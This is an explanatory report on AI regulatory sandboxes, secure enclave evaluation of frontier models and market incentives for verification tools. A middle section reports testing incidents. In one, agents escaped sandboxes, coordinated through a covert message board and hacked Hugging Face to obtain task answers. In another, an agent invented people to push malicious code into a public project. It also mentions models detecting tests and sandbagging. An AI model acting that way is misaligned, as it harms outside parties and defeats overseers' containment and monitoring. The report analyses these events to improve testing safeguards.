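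The change may make sandboxes less attractive, because more firms can now test on real users without joining one. Firms that test outside a sandbox would not get the exit report or the sandbox's protection from fines.

### One sandbox in 27 countries

The AI Act originally required every member state to have or share a sandbox by 2 August 2026. In May 2026, only one of the 27 states had a sandbox operating, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That month, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline, and the amended law now sets it at 2 August 2027.

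*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) gives an earlier count, from August 2025, taken from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Spain had the only working sandbox, five countries were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. (These figures add up to 26, so one country is missing.) *Unlocking Innovation*, an overview of the national schemes, also treats Denmark's sandbox as operational, though it focuses on data protection and did not yet cover the AI Act. The number is therefore one or two, depending on whether a sandbox has to cover the AI Act to count.

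The delay is partly because countries have been waiting for the details. The Commission published draft rules for setting up and running the sandboxes in December 2025, but it had not adopted them when Marcelin wrote in April 2026. The draft would make sandboxes free for small firms and let authorities recover their costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

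### Schemes that waive rules

A test under existing law can't show what would happen without a rule, so somebody has to waive the rule to find out. Suppose the law requires a doctor to approve every repeat prescription. If a doctor checks each one that an AI system proposes, the regulator will learn how often the doctor disagrees, but not what would happen if nobody checked.

Utah created roughly this kind of sandbox through its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which set up an office that can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with individual firms. An agreement can reduce fines, give a firm time to correct a violation before it faces a penalty, and set out when the firm must compensate users. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system would renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one.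 Doctors would review the first renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone, which limits the danger to early patients.

Texas has a broader scheme under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. A firm can test a system for up to 36 months, and the state's attorney general can't prosecute it for breaking a rule that the state has waived. Participants must report every quarter on how the system performs and what risks they have found. Texas can't waive the Act's own bans, such as the one on building AI to encourage suicide.

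Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would do something similar for federal regulations. A firm would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would send the request to the agencies responsible for the rules. If an agency didn't respond within 90 days, the office could assume it had no objection. President Trump's AI Action Plan also supports sandboxes across the country, according to IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes*, a list kept by an association of privacy professionals.

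In October 2025, the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would relax particular regulations for supervised tests and make successful changes permanent. The government ruled out weakening safety rules, workers' protections or fundamental rights.

| Scheme | What it can relax | Longest test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | State rules and penalties, through individual agreements | 12 months, plus one 12-month extension | Created in 2024, with agreements signed |
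| Texas | State rules named in the approval, but not the AI law's own bans | 36 months, or longer for good cause | Law in force since January 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable to ten | Bill introduced in September 2025 |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Particular regulations, sector by sector | A limited period, to be decided | Proposed in October 2025 |

Cruz's plan is the least like an experiment, because a regulator should be able to learn what it needs about most products in much less than ten years. A firm with a ten-year waiver is in effect under a different law from its competitors. Treating an agency's silence as consent is also risky, since the agencies with the fewest staff would be the most likely to miss the deadline. Utah's one-year agreements are easier to end if something goes wrong.

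### What the tests found

Spain's sandbox began hosting 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025. Marcelin reports that the Spanish regulator drew on this experience to publish guidelines in December 2025 on complying with the AI Act. This is a good result because firms outside the sandbox can use the guidelines too.

The AI Airlock's first round received 40 applications and accepted five, four of which finished, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). In one test, the firm AutoMedica asked its product 436 medical questions. The product looks up official British clinical guidelines before answering, and it invented nothing. A comparison model without this feature invented information in 23 answers, about 5%. The difference is convincing, but zero errors in 436 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, which could mean thousands of false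 answers in a busy health service.

Another firm, Newton's Tree, tested a system that monitors medical AI in use. It reviewed 180 reports from two hospitals and found that clinicians at one of them relied too much on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure and inexperience contributed. In the second round, experts discussing TORTUS were concerned that doctors would check its notes less carefully as they came to trust it.

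These findings matter because many AI rules rely on a human to catch the machine's mistakes. The MHRA concluded that firms should monitor whether human review is still working, for example by tracking how long people spend on each output and how much they edit it. A laboratory test before sale probably could not have found this problem.

The Airlock also exposed a weakness in how firms test language models. Philips used one model to write 4,000 synthetic radiology reports and another to help grade the results. MHRA warned that a model grading another model may repeat the other's errors instead of finding them. Philips also ran out of time to check whether its product's summaries were clinically accurate.

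Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox grew out of a 2025 pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The sandbox doesn't waive rules or supervise legal compliance. Participants found that they often had to create their own realistic test data and needed to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They also learned to compare an AI grader's judgments with human ones before trusting it. The government used these lessons in a voluntary guide to testing applications built on language models.

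| Scheme | Participants | What they tested | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12 AI systems | Whether high-risk systems meet the AI Act | Guidelines for all firms |
| AI Airlock, first round | 4 firms finished | Invented answers, synthetic data, explanations and monitoring | Recommendations for new guidance |
| AI Airlock, second round | 7 products | Limits on a product's purpose, updates after sale, and diagnostic performance | 31 recommendations, 13 of them to MHRA |
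| Singapore, pilot | 17 organisations and 16 testers | Generative AI in real applications | Voluntary testing guide |
| Utah | Firms with individual agreements | AI in areas such as mental health and prescriptions | 2025 law on mental health chatbots |

Utah's chatbot law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and restricts the sale of their health information. The state's AI office had studied mental health and signed its first agreement with a firm in that field. But the legislature passed the law within months, so it was probably based more on the office's discussions with experts than on trial results.

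The Airlock has been slower to change anything. The second-round report's recommendations include legislation on how a firm could get advance approval for planned updates to its AI, but MHRA says on its website that the report is not formal guidance. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the round, found that participants liked the process but wanted it to lead to clearer guidance and policy changes. A third round will run for three years from April 2026, which should be long enough to judge whether MHRA acts on the recommendations.

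### Why investors like sandboxes

The best measurements of what a sandbox does for firms come from finance. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied 118 firms that entered the FCA's sandbox in five groups between 2016 and 2019. It compared firms that had already entered with firms that the FCA would accept later. Firms that apply to a sandbox may be better than average to begin with, so comparing them with all other start-ups would be misleading. The paper also matched sandbox firms with firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender.

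The two methods produced almost the same estimates. Entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or $700,000, and its chance of raising any capital by 50%. The 2024 version of the study also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

The researchers attribute this partly to lower regulatory costs. Each firm had a case officer to help it through the rules, and firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less. Younger and smaller firms gained more, as did firms seeking investors who didn't already know them. This suggests that investors treated acceptance into the sandbox as a sign of quality.

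None of this evidence measures safety, because investors want to know whether a firm will make money, and a product can be profitable while harming its customers or people who never bought it. A start-up that sells expensive loans to people who can't repay them might attract plenty of capital. Cornelli and colleagues said in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability.

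The effect on funding was strongest in the first six months after firms entered the sandbox. The tests lasted six months and firms submitted their final reports at the end, so many investors must have decided before there were any results. To measure safety, a regulator would have to follow sandbox firms and similar firms outside the sandbox for years and compare complaints, accidents and enforcement cases.

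### Small and willing groups

Eleven firms or products have completed the Airlock across its two rounds, out of 91 applications. All of them volunteered, and in the first round the MHRA favoured firms that already had the data and systems needed for testing. A careless firm has little reason to invite a regulator to examine its product, so these products are probably better than average.

If one in five medical AI products had a particular serious flaw, even a random group of seven would have about a 21% chance (0.8<sup>7</sup>) of including no product with that flaw. A regulator shouldn't use a sandbox to estimate how common a problem is, or conclude that a problem doesn't exist because no participant had it.

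One good example from a sandbox is enough to show that a rule is unclear. The MHRA learned from TORTUS alone that a note-taking product can take on other functions. It also chose several products for each regulatory problem to see whether the same difficulty recurred. But to measure error rates, a regulator needs larger studies and compulsory incident reports from firms that didn't volunteer for the sandbox.

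### Too close to the firms?

A regulator that spends months helping a firm may become reluctant to criticise it, or may start to see the rules from the firm's point of view. Economists call this regulatory capture. The firm also has more influence over future rules than its competitors outside the sandbox, and far more than the people its product might harm.

The Airlock gives some reason to worry about this. In the first round, MHRA's team did not examine the firms' technical files or see their test data. MHRA considered this appropriate because it wanted to find problems with the rules, not to approve products. But a regulator that relies on a firm's own account of its tests can't easily tell whether a problem is with the rule or the product. Some participants in the second round also said that people with more regulatory expertise dominated the workshops.

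Marcelin warns that companies in the EU may deliberately choose less strict sandboxes, and that some countries will fund theirs better than others. A country that wants to attract AI firms has a motive to be lenient, and authorities in other EU countries will take its exit reports into account.

The Airlock has some protection against capture. Outside experts advise it, two independent teams have evaluated it, and MHRA published the Airlock's weaknesses along with its results. The EU requires authorities to publish annual reports on their sandboxes, including any incidents. Regulators could go further by using one group of staff to advise a firm and another to assess its product later, and by testing a sample of the firm's claims themselves. They could also publish every exit report with trade secrets removed, instead of letting the firm veto publication.

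Publishing exit reports would also help keep firms from using sandbox entry as a seal of approval. The FCA looked for consumer safeguards when it selected firms, so acceptance wasn't meaningless, but it came before the test. A hospital that sees "accepted into the regulator's sandbox" in a brochure might reasonably assume that the regulator has found the product safe. Regulators could let firms mention a sandbox only if they link to the exit report and state that the regulator has not approved the product.

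### The cost of supervision

The MHRA says it has £3.6 million for the Airlock's next three years, or £1.2 million a year. If it took seven products a year, as in the second round, it could spend about £170,000 on each. At that rate, accepting all 51 applicants would cost almost £9 million a year.

Sandboxes also demand work from firms. In the first round, some found that the test plans took longer to write than they had expected, and the short schedule limited what they could test. Technical experts in the second round thought testing should take six to 12 months, instead of the roughly five months available. Longer tests would probably give better results, but would require fewer participants or a larger budget.

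Spending on a sandbox can still be worthwhile if it leads to guidance that many firms use. Spain's guidelines might save hundreds of companies from paying lawyers to answer the same question. If a sandbox produces only private advice for a few firms, the money might be better spent on inspectors. Small countries could share a sandbox, which the AI Act allows, and larger firms could pay for their own supervision.

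### Little help with frontier models

Sandboxes have mostly attracted small firms with specific products. In the Airlock's second round, 76% of applications came from micro or small enterprises and 8% from large ones. Developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, have less need for a regulator's endorsement to attract investors.

The amended AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office open its own sandbox, mainly for systems built on a model that the provider or another company in its group made. Small firms will have priority, although few build both a large model and the product that uses it.

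Sandboxes are also poorly suited to the most serious dangers, because they mainly limit where and for how long a product is used. A regulator can restrict an X-ray tool to two hospitals for six months, which works well if the worst outcome is a few wrong results that a radiologist will catch. But if a model could carry out a cyberattack, a single user or an escape from the test might be enough to cause great harm, and an agreement between the developer and the regulator wouldn't physically prevent it. The regulator would need to contain the model before letting anyone use it.

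Sandboxes are still relevant to products built on frontier models. Firms in the Airlock pointed out that when a product depends on another company's model, an update to that model can change how the product behaves. A regulator could use a sandbox to work out what notice the model's developer should give and which tests the firm should repeat after each update. This would help hospitals and banks, though it wouldn't show whether the model itself was safe to release.

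## How can a regulator test a powerful model securely?

A secure test has to protect the developer's weights, the regulator's questions and, if the model can write and run code, people outside the test. Confidential computing can help protect the weights and the questions, but it does much less to contain the model, and containment is what failed in the tests of 2026.

### Who sees the weights and the questions?

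The simplest test is to send the model questions over the internet, as a customer would. The developer keeps the weights, but its computers receive every question in plain text. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but they can still leak into training by accident, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

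Some tests also require more access than reading the model's answers. An evaluator might want to examine the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Developers can allow this on their own premises, where the evaluator uses the company's computers and leaves without the weights. The evaluator's questions still pass through the developer's machines, and the developer decides how much the evaluator can see.

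A regulator with its own copy of the weights could run any test in private, but developers rarely agree to hand the weights over. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep a test secret. They instead propose a joint enclave, a protected area of a computer that neither side can look into.

| Arrangement | What the regulator can study | Who could see the weights | Who could see the questions |
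|---|---|---|---|
| Queries over the internet | Answers | Developer | Both |
| Work on the developer's premises | Answers, and internals if the developer agrees | Developer, and perhaps the regulator's staff | Both |
| Copy of the weights | Everything | Both | Regulator |
| Joint enclave | Whatever both sides approve | Developer | Regulator |

### A test inside an enclave

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

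1. The developer and the regulator agree on the test and on who will receive the results. One of them rents a suitable machine, which lets that side switch the machine off but gives it no other privileges.
2. The machine starts the enclave. Each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before starting it, and the processor signs the full set of hashes.
3. Each side requests an attestation report and compares the hashes in it with those of the software it agreed to. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software to find out what the hashes should be.
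4. If necessary, each side gives the other a fake version of its model or questions, so that both can write code that will work with the real ones.
5. Each side sends its code and its secret material into the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both have approved it.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever should get them and shuts down. Its encryption keys disappear with it.

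Reviewing the code is difficult because it may contain secrets too. A developer could hide the parts that reveal how its model works, but hidden code might copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include operations such as addition and multiplication, and exclude anything that can use the network.

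The regulator and the developer also have to decide how much detail leaves the enclave. If only a total score does, neither side learns much about the other's secrets, but the regulator can't check whether the grading program made mistakes. Full answers would allow that check, but the regulator should keep them from the developer, because an answer about a particular poison reveals most of the question.

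An enclave doesn't guarantee a fair result. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't prevent this. If 27 equally good versions took a test whose scores typically vary by 2 points through chance, the best would score about 4 points too high on average. The regulator should therefore record every attempt.

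A developer might also train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to this a very difficult open problem. The developer could also submit one model and sell another. To prevent that, the enclave could release a hash of the weights, and the developer's public service could later attest that it runs the same ones. Microsoft's confidential service for running AI models already offers something similar. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model and its software, and customers can verify the policy.

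### From five questions to a commercial model

The first test of this kind between two organisations took place in 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how they put GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset into an enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

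Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that went to transferring the material, running the model and returning the results. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving the test. A real test with lawyers and secret code would take much longer.

Neither the model nor the questions were secret, so a leak would have harmed no one. That changed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its commercial models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the tests as a way to evaluate a model without handing over either the questions or the weights. AVERI, an American institute that studies AI auditing, ran one test with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as chemical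 weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second with its own questions about harmful content.

The test with AVERI ran on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google hasn't published the model's size, but if each weight took two bytes, a common size, the chip could have held at most 40 billion of them. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such chips. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Large clusters also create a new risk, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works.

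Trask and colleagues say the enclave slows computing by less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, and they did not measure it in the Gemini test. At that rate, a 10-hour test would take at most about half an hour longer, so the slowdown is unlikely to deter regulators.

The bigger limitation is how much AVERI had to trust Google. Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break them. In this test, Google owned the model and the cloud, and its service also checked the attestation reports. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't build an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to check its hashes.

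A regulator could reduce this dependence by using a cloud company with no stake in the result, as the 2024 pilot did, and by checking the attestation for itself. Confidential-computing hardware can also be attacked physically, which is another reason to choose carefully where it is housed.

### Mathematical proof of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof would let a regulator confirm which model produced an answer without trusting any hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each question, the developer returns the model's answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The regulator can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

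These proofs are still slow to produce. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 answers would take 250 hours. A model with a trillion parameters is about 77 times as large, so a single proof might take 19 hours if the time rose in proportion. Newer methods may be faster, and many large models use only some of their weights for each answer, but an overhead of 5% is very hard to beat.

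The regulator could have the developer commit to all 1,000 answers, then ask for proofs of only 30 chosen at random, which would take 7.5 hours. As with random return requests for chips, this would probably expose a developer that had used a different model for a tenth of the answers.

However, the developer sees the regulator's questions because it has to run the model on them. A proof protects the weights and shows which model answered, but a regulator that wants to reuse its questions still needs an enclave. The developer can also run the model on encrypted questions, but this takes far more computation still.

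### Keeping the model inside

Neither enclaves nor proofs stop a model from attacking other computers. An enclave can make an attack harder to notice, because the machine's operator can't see what the model is doing. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model altered its surroundings, since the hashes would no longer match. But the enclave they describe calculates those hashes as the software loads, so it would need further checks to catch later changes.

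AISI tests AI agents with Inspect, a free set of tools it released in 2024. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions. The model runs on one system and sends commands to a sandbox on another, so the tester can limit what those commands reach. In August 2025, AISI added a toolkit for building sandboxes.

A tester first has to choose how strongly to isolate the sandbox. A container starts quickly but shares the core of its operating system with the host computer. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent that takes control of it still has to get past another barrier. For the most dangerous tests, a regulator could use separate physical machines that hold no passwords or data for other systems.

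It is safest to give the agent no network connection, but agents often need to download software. A tester can copy the necessary files into the sandbox beforehand, or allow connections only to an approved list of addresses. With an approved list, a flaw in any of the listed services could let the agent out.

Simulated services can make a closed sandbox more realistic. A tester can give an agent a fake mail server and invented recipients to find out whether it would send fraudulent emails. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. In September 2026 it reported a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that was fully simulated, so no real company was at risk. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

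Simulations have a drawback too, because a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in one. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of its research activities, even though AISI had taken steps to prevent this.

Finally, the tester needs logs and a rule for stopping. The logs should be stored where the agent can't edit them. The stop rule should specify in advance what ends a test, such as contact with an unapproved address, and who can restart it. A monitor for hacking tests has to check the target as well as the technique, because stopping every attack would prevent the test from measuring what the agent can do.

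### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The models ran as agents in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach a shared internal service for installing software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, used it to exchange messages and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the tasks.

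OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security investigation after the service failed. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing without understanding that the agents had been communicating.
- **8 July:** agents had re-established the message board.
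- **10 to 12 July:** agents found Hugging Face passwords that somebody had left exposed, then entered the company's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **19 and 20 July:** an alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it then connected to the attack.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used four accounts on four other services. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

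OpenAI had better safeguards than it used in these tests. It was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but did not do so here. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also left out the instructions and controls it gives to models for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In a later test, adding the ChatGPT versions of those instructions and controls reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

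The choice of tasks made things worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An agent that can't solve a task honestly has more reason to cheat, so testers should check that each task is possible and give the agent an acceptable way to stop.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a 91-page independent analysis. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warning in May and the days up to 19 July, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

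### Anthropic's outside tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic later acknowledged problems with the models too, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

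The outside company was Irregular, an Israeli start-up. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links it to incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI describes the ExploitGym tests as internal, so the article doesn't show that Irregular ran them. When several developers depend on the same testing firm, one mistake in its set-up can affect all of them. A regulator that hires such a firm should inspect the sandbox itself before the first test.

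### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI had its own incident that month while comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models 122 times in total, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

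Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, or about 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. This is a poor estimate of how often the model would do the same elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, AISI also mistakenly gave the agent a prompt that made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that prompt.

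AISI had given the agents internet access, and none escaped from its sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see what the models could do at full strength. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. A faster shutdown would have made little difference after three days of activity, but real-time monitoring of the test might have prevented most of it.

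A stronger sandbox would probably have helped OpenAI, but it would not have helped AISI, which had left the connection open on purpose. Anthropic needed someone to check the configuration. Live monitoring could have limited the damage in all three cases.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation.

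Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks. It then added a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor tests continuously and check whether each task is possible. Before the real test, they must also have the model search the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision.

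OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or testing. After one of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. Agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be automatic in severe cases.

In October, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, turned similar lessons into ten voluntary practices. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. This would have been useful to OpenAI in early July, when it resumed testing and the agents were back on a message board within days. Another is to notify the government, but the document doesn't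 oblige companies to do so.

### Who has a right to test?

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether it complies, if the developer's documents don't settle this, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access through the developer's query interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

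This is a power to investigate, and a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The law also doesn't specify what kind of access is appropriate in a particular case. An enclave could be a good compromise when a developer objects to handing over its weights, but the Commission would need one large enough for the model. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to fill this gap in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which draws on discussions with 39 experts, including some from the developers.

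Britain has no comparable power. AISI tests models before release because developers let it. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In the US, the Trump administration has also chosen voluntary cybersecurity tests.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see training runs and early warnings that a pre-release test would miss, such as the messages OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

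On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The usefulness of these promises will depend on their terms. An evaluator who can see only what the company selects may miss the most important problems, and one who needs the company's permission to publish may be unable to report them. The companies could make their promises more credible by letting evaluators choose which dates and systems to examine, and by agreeing in advance that evaluators can take serious findings to a regulator.

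## Why might the market deliver these tools too late?

Companies usually build a product when enough customers will pay for it. Tools for checking AI rules mainly benefit governments and the public, while the chip owners and AI companies that would have to install them often gain little. Economists call benefits to people outside a sale positive externalities, and markets tend to supply too little of the products that create them.

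### Little reason to buy

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, those chips would have cost $13.5 billion. The manufacturer is usually paid its price wherever a chip ends up, so preventing smuggling earns it nothing directly and may reduce its sales. Honest buyers don't gain much from location checks either, because the checks don't make a chip faster and they give a foreign government information about its owner.

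In 2020, the German chipmaker Infineon worked out what it would take to add location tracking to its microcontrollers (small, cheap processors), with the final programming done in secure rooms at a subcontractor. This would have turned a $2 chip into a $5 chip, partly because Infineon would have had to order a minimum quantity and keep the rooms fully occupied, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Infineon settled for a key in each chip that proves where the chip was made. An extra $3 wouldn't matter on an AI chip, but somebody would still have to pay for secure production before knowing how many customers wanted it.

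Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a rough guess at the extra cost AI developers would tolerate for security hardware. They suggest 1–2% of the cost of a data centre in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it. For a $1 billion data centre, regulation would raise the tolerable cost from $10–20 million to $50 million.

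Location pings would cost far less than this, at roughly $25 to $125 per chip each year for the timing servers. Getting the manufacturer's cooperation is a bigger obstacle than price, because many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A start-up can't sell a firmware update that adds location pings to Nvidia's chips unless Nvidia agrees to sign it.

Developers fear that watermarking their output will drive users away. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not released it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked text and a rival didn't. If every developer marked its text, these users would have no unmarked rival to switch to, but each developer does best when only its rivals use the mark. A law covering all developers would remove most of this problem, though people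 could still switch to open-weight models.

Developers have a better reason to put watermarks in the models themselves, because these can help catch people who steal the models. However, a developer can't easily tell a strong watermark from a weak one, so the inventor of a better method may struggle to charge more for it. Hardware has a similar problem. Petrie and colleagues point out that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips, so buyers and regulators have no standard to cite in a contract or rule.

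Secure test facilities have very few potential customers. Suppose one costs $20 million to build and lasts four years. If regulators run 10 tests a year, construction costs $500,000 per test, compared with $25,000 if they run 200. Governments also have a reason to wait for each other. If Britain pays for a test and publishes the result, every other country learns for free whether the model is dangerous.

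### Rules and tools that wait for each other

A legal requirement would create customers for all these tools, but legislators are reluctant to require tools that may not work. Without a requirement, companies have little reason to develop them, so legislators still have no working tools to require.

A company that opposes a rule has little reason to show that it could comply, so disputes over whether the technology exists can last a long time. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act said in May 2025 that the technology existed, according to Newsroom America, but the chip industry's trade association was still publicly questioning this in March 2026. If Congressman Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia is right, Congress spent more than a year arguing about whether the technology existed when the main manufacturer already knew that it did.

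The wording of a rule can also weaken the incentive to invent something better. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 called for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law (quoted in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman 2026). This protects companies from impossible demands, but it creates no demand for a tamper-proof enclosure that a start-up will have ready in 2029. The study that the June 2026 amendment requires from the Commerce Department could settle the argument about pings, but it can't show how well unbuilt hardware would work.

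Suppliers also have to worry that governments will withdraw a rule. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls to create much of the early demand for secure AI hardware. From 2026, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework would have required extensive security measures at certain overseas data centres that ran export-controlled models. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, then formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Any company that had developed products for those data centres would have lost its expected customers.

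Companies can also spend money opposing rules. According to Eastland, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying chips. The figure is Banks's own, and the bill was not about tracking, but $5 million is more than five times what IAPS estimates location-ping firmware would cost.

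Legislators don't always wait for the tools to be ready. The EU passed its duty to mark AI-generated content in 2024, two years before it applied, and limited the duty to what was technically feasible. The detailed code of practice appeared only in June 2026, less than two months before the deadline. Companies had little time to adapt to the code, but they had known since 2024 that they would need some kind of mark.

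### How long the tools would take

Most published lead times are expert guesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the widest set. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They assume that governments would respond as urgently as the US did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they report low confidence in most of the figures.

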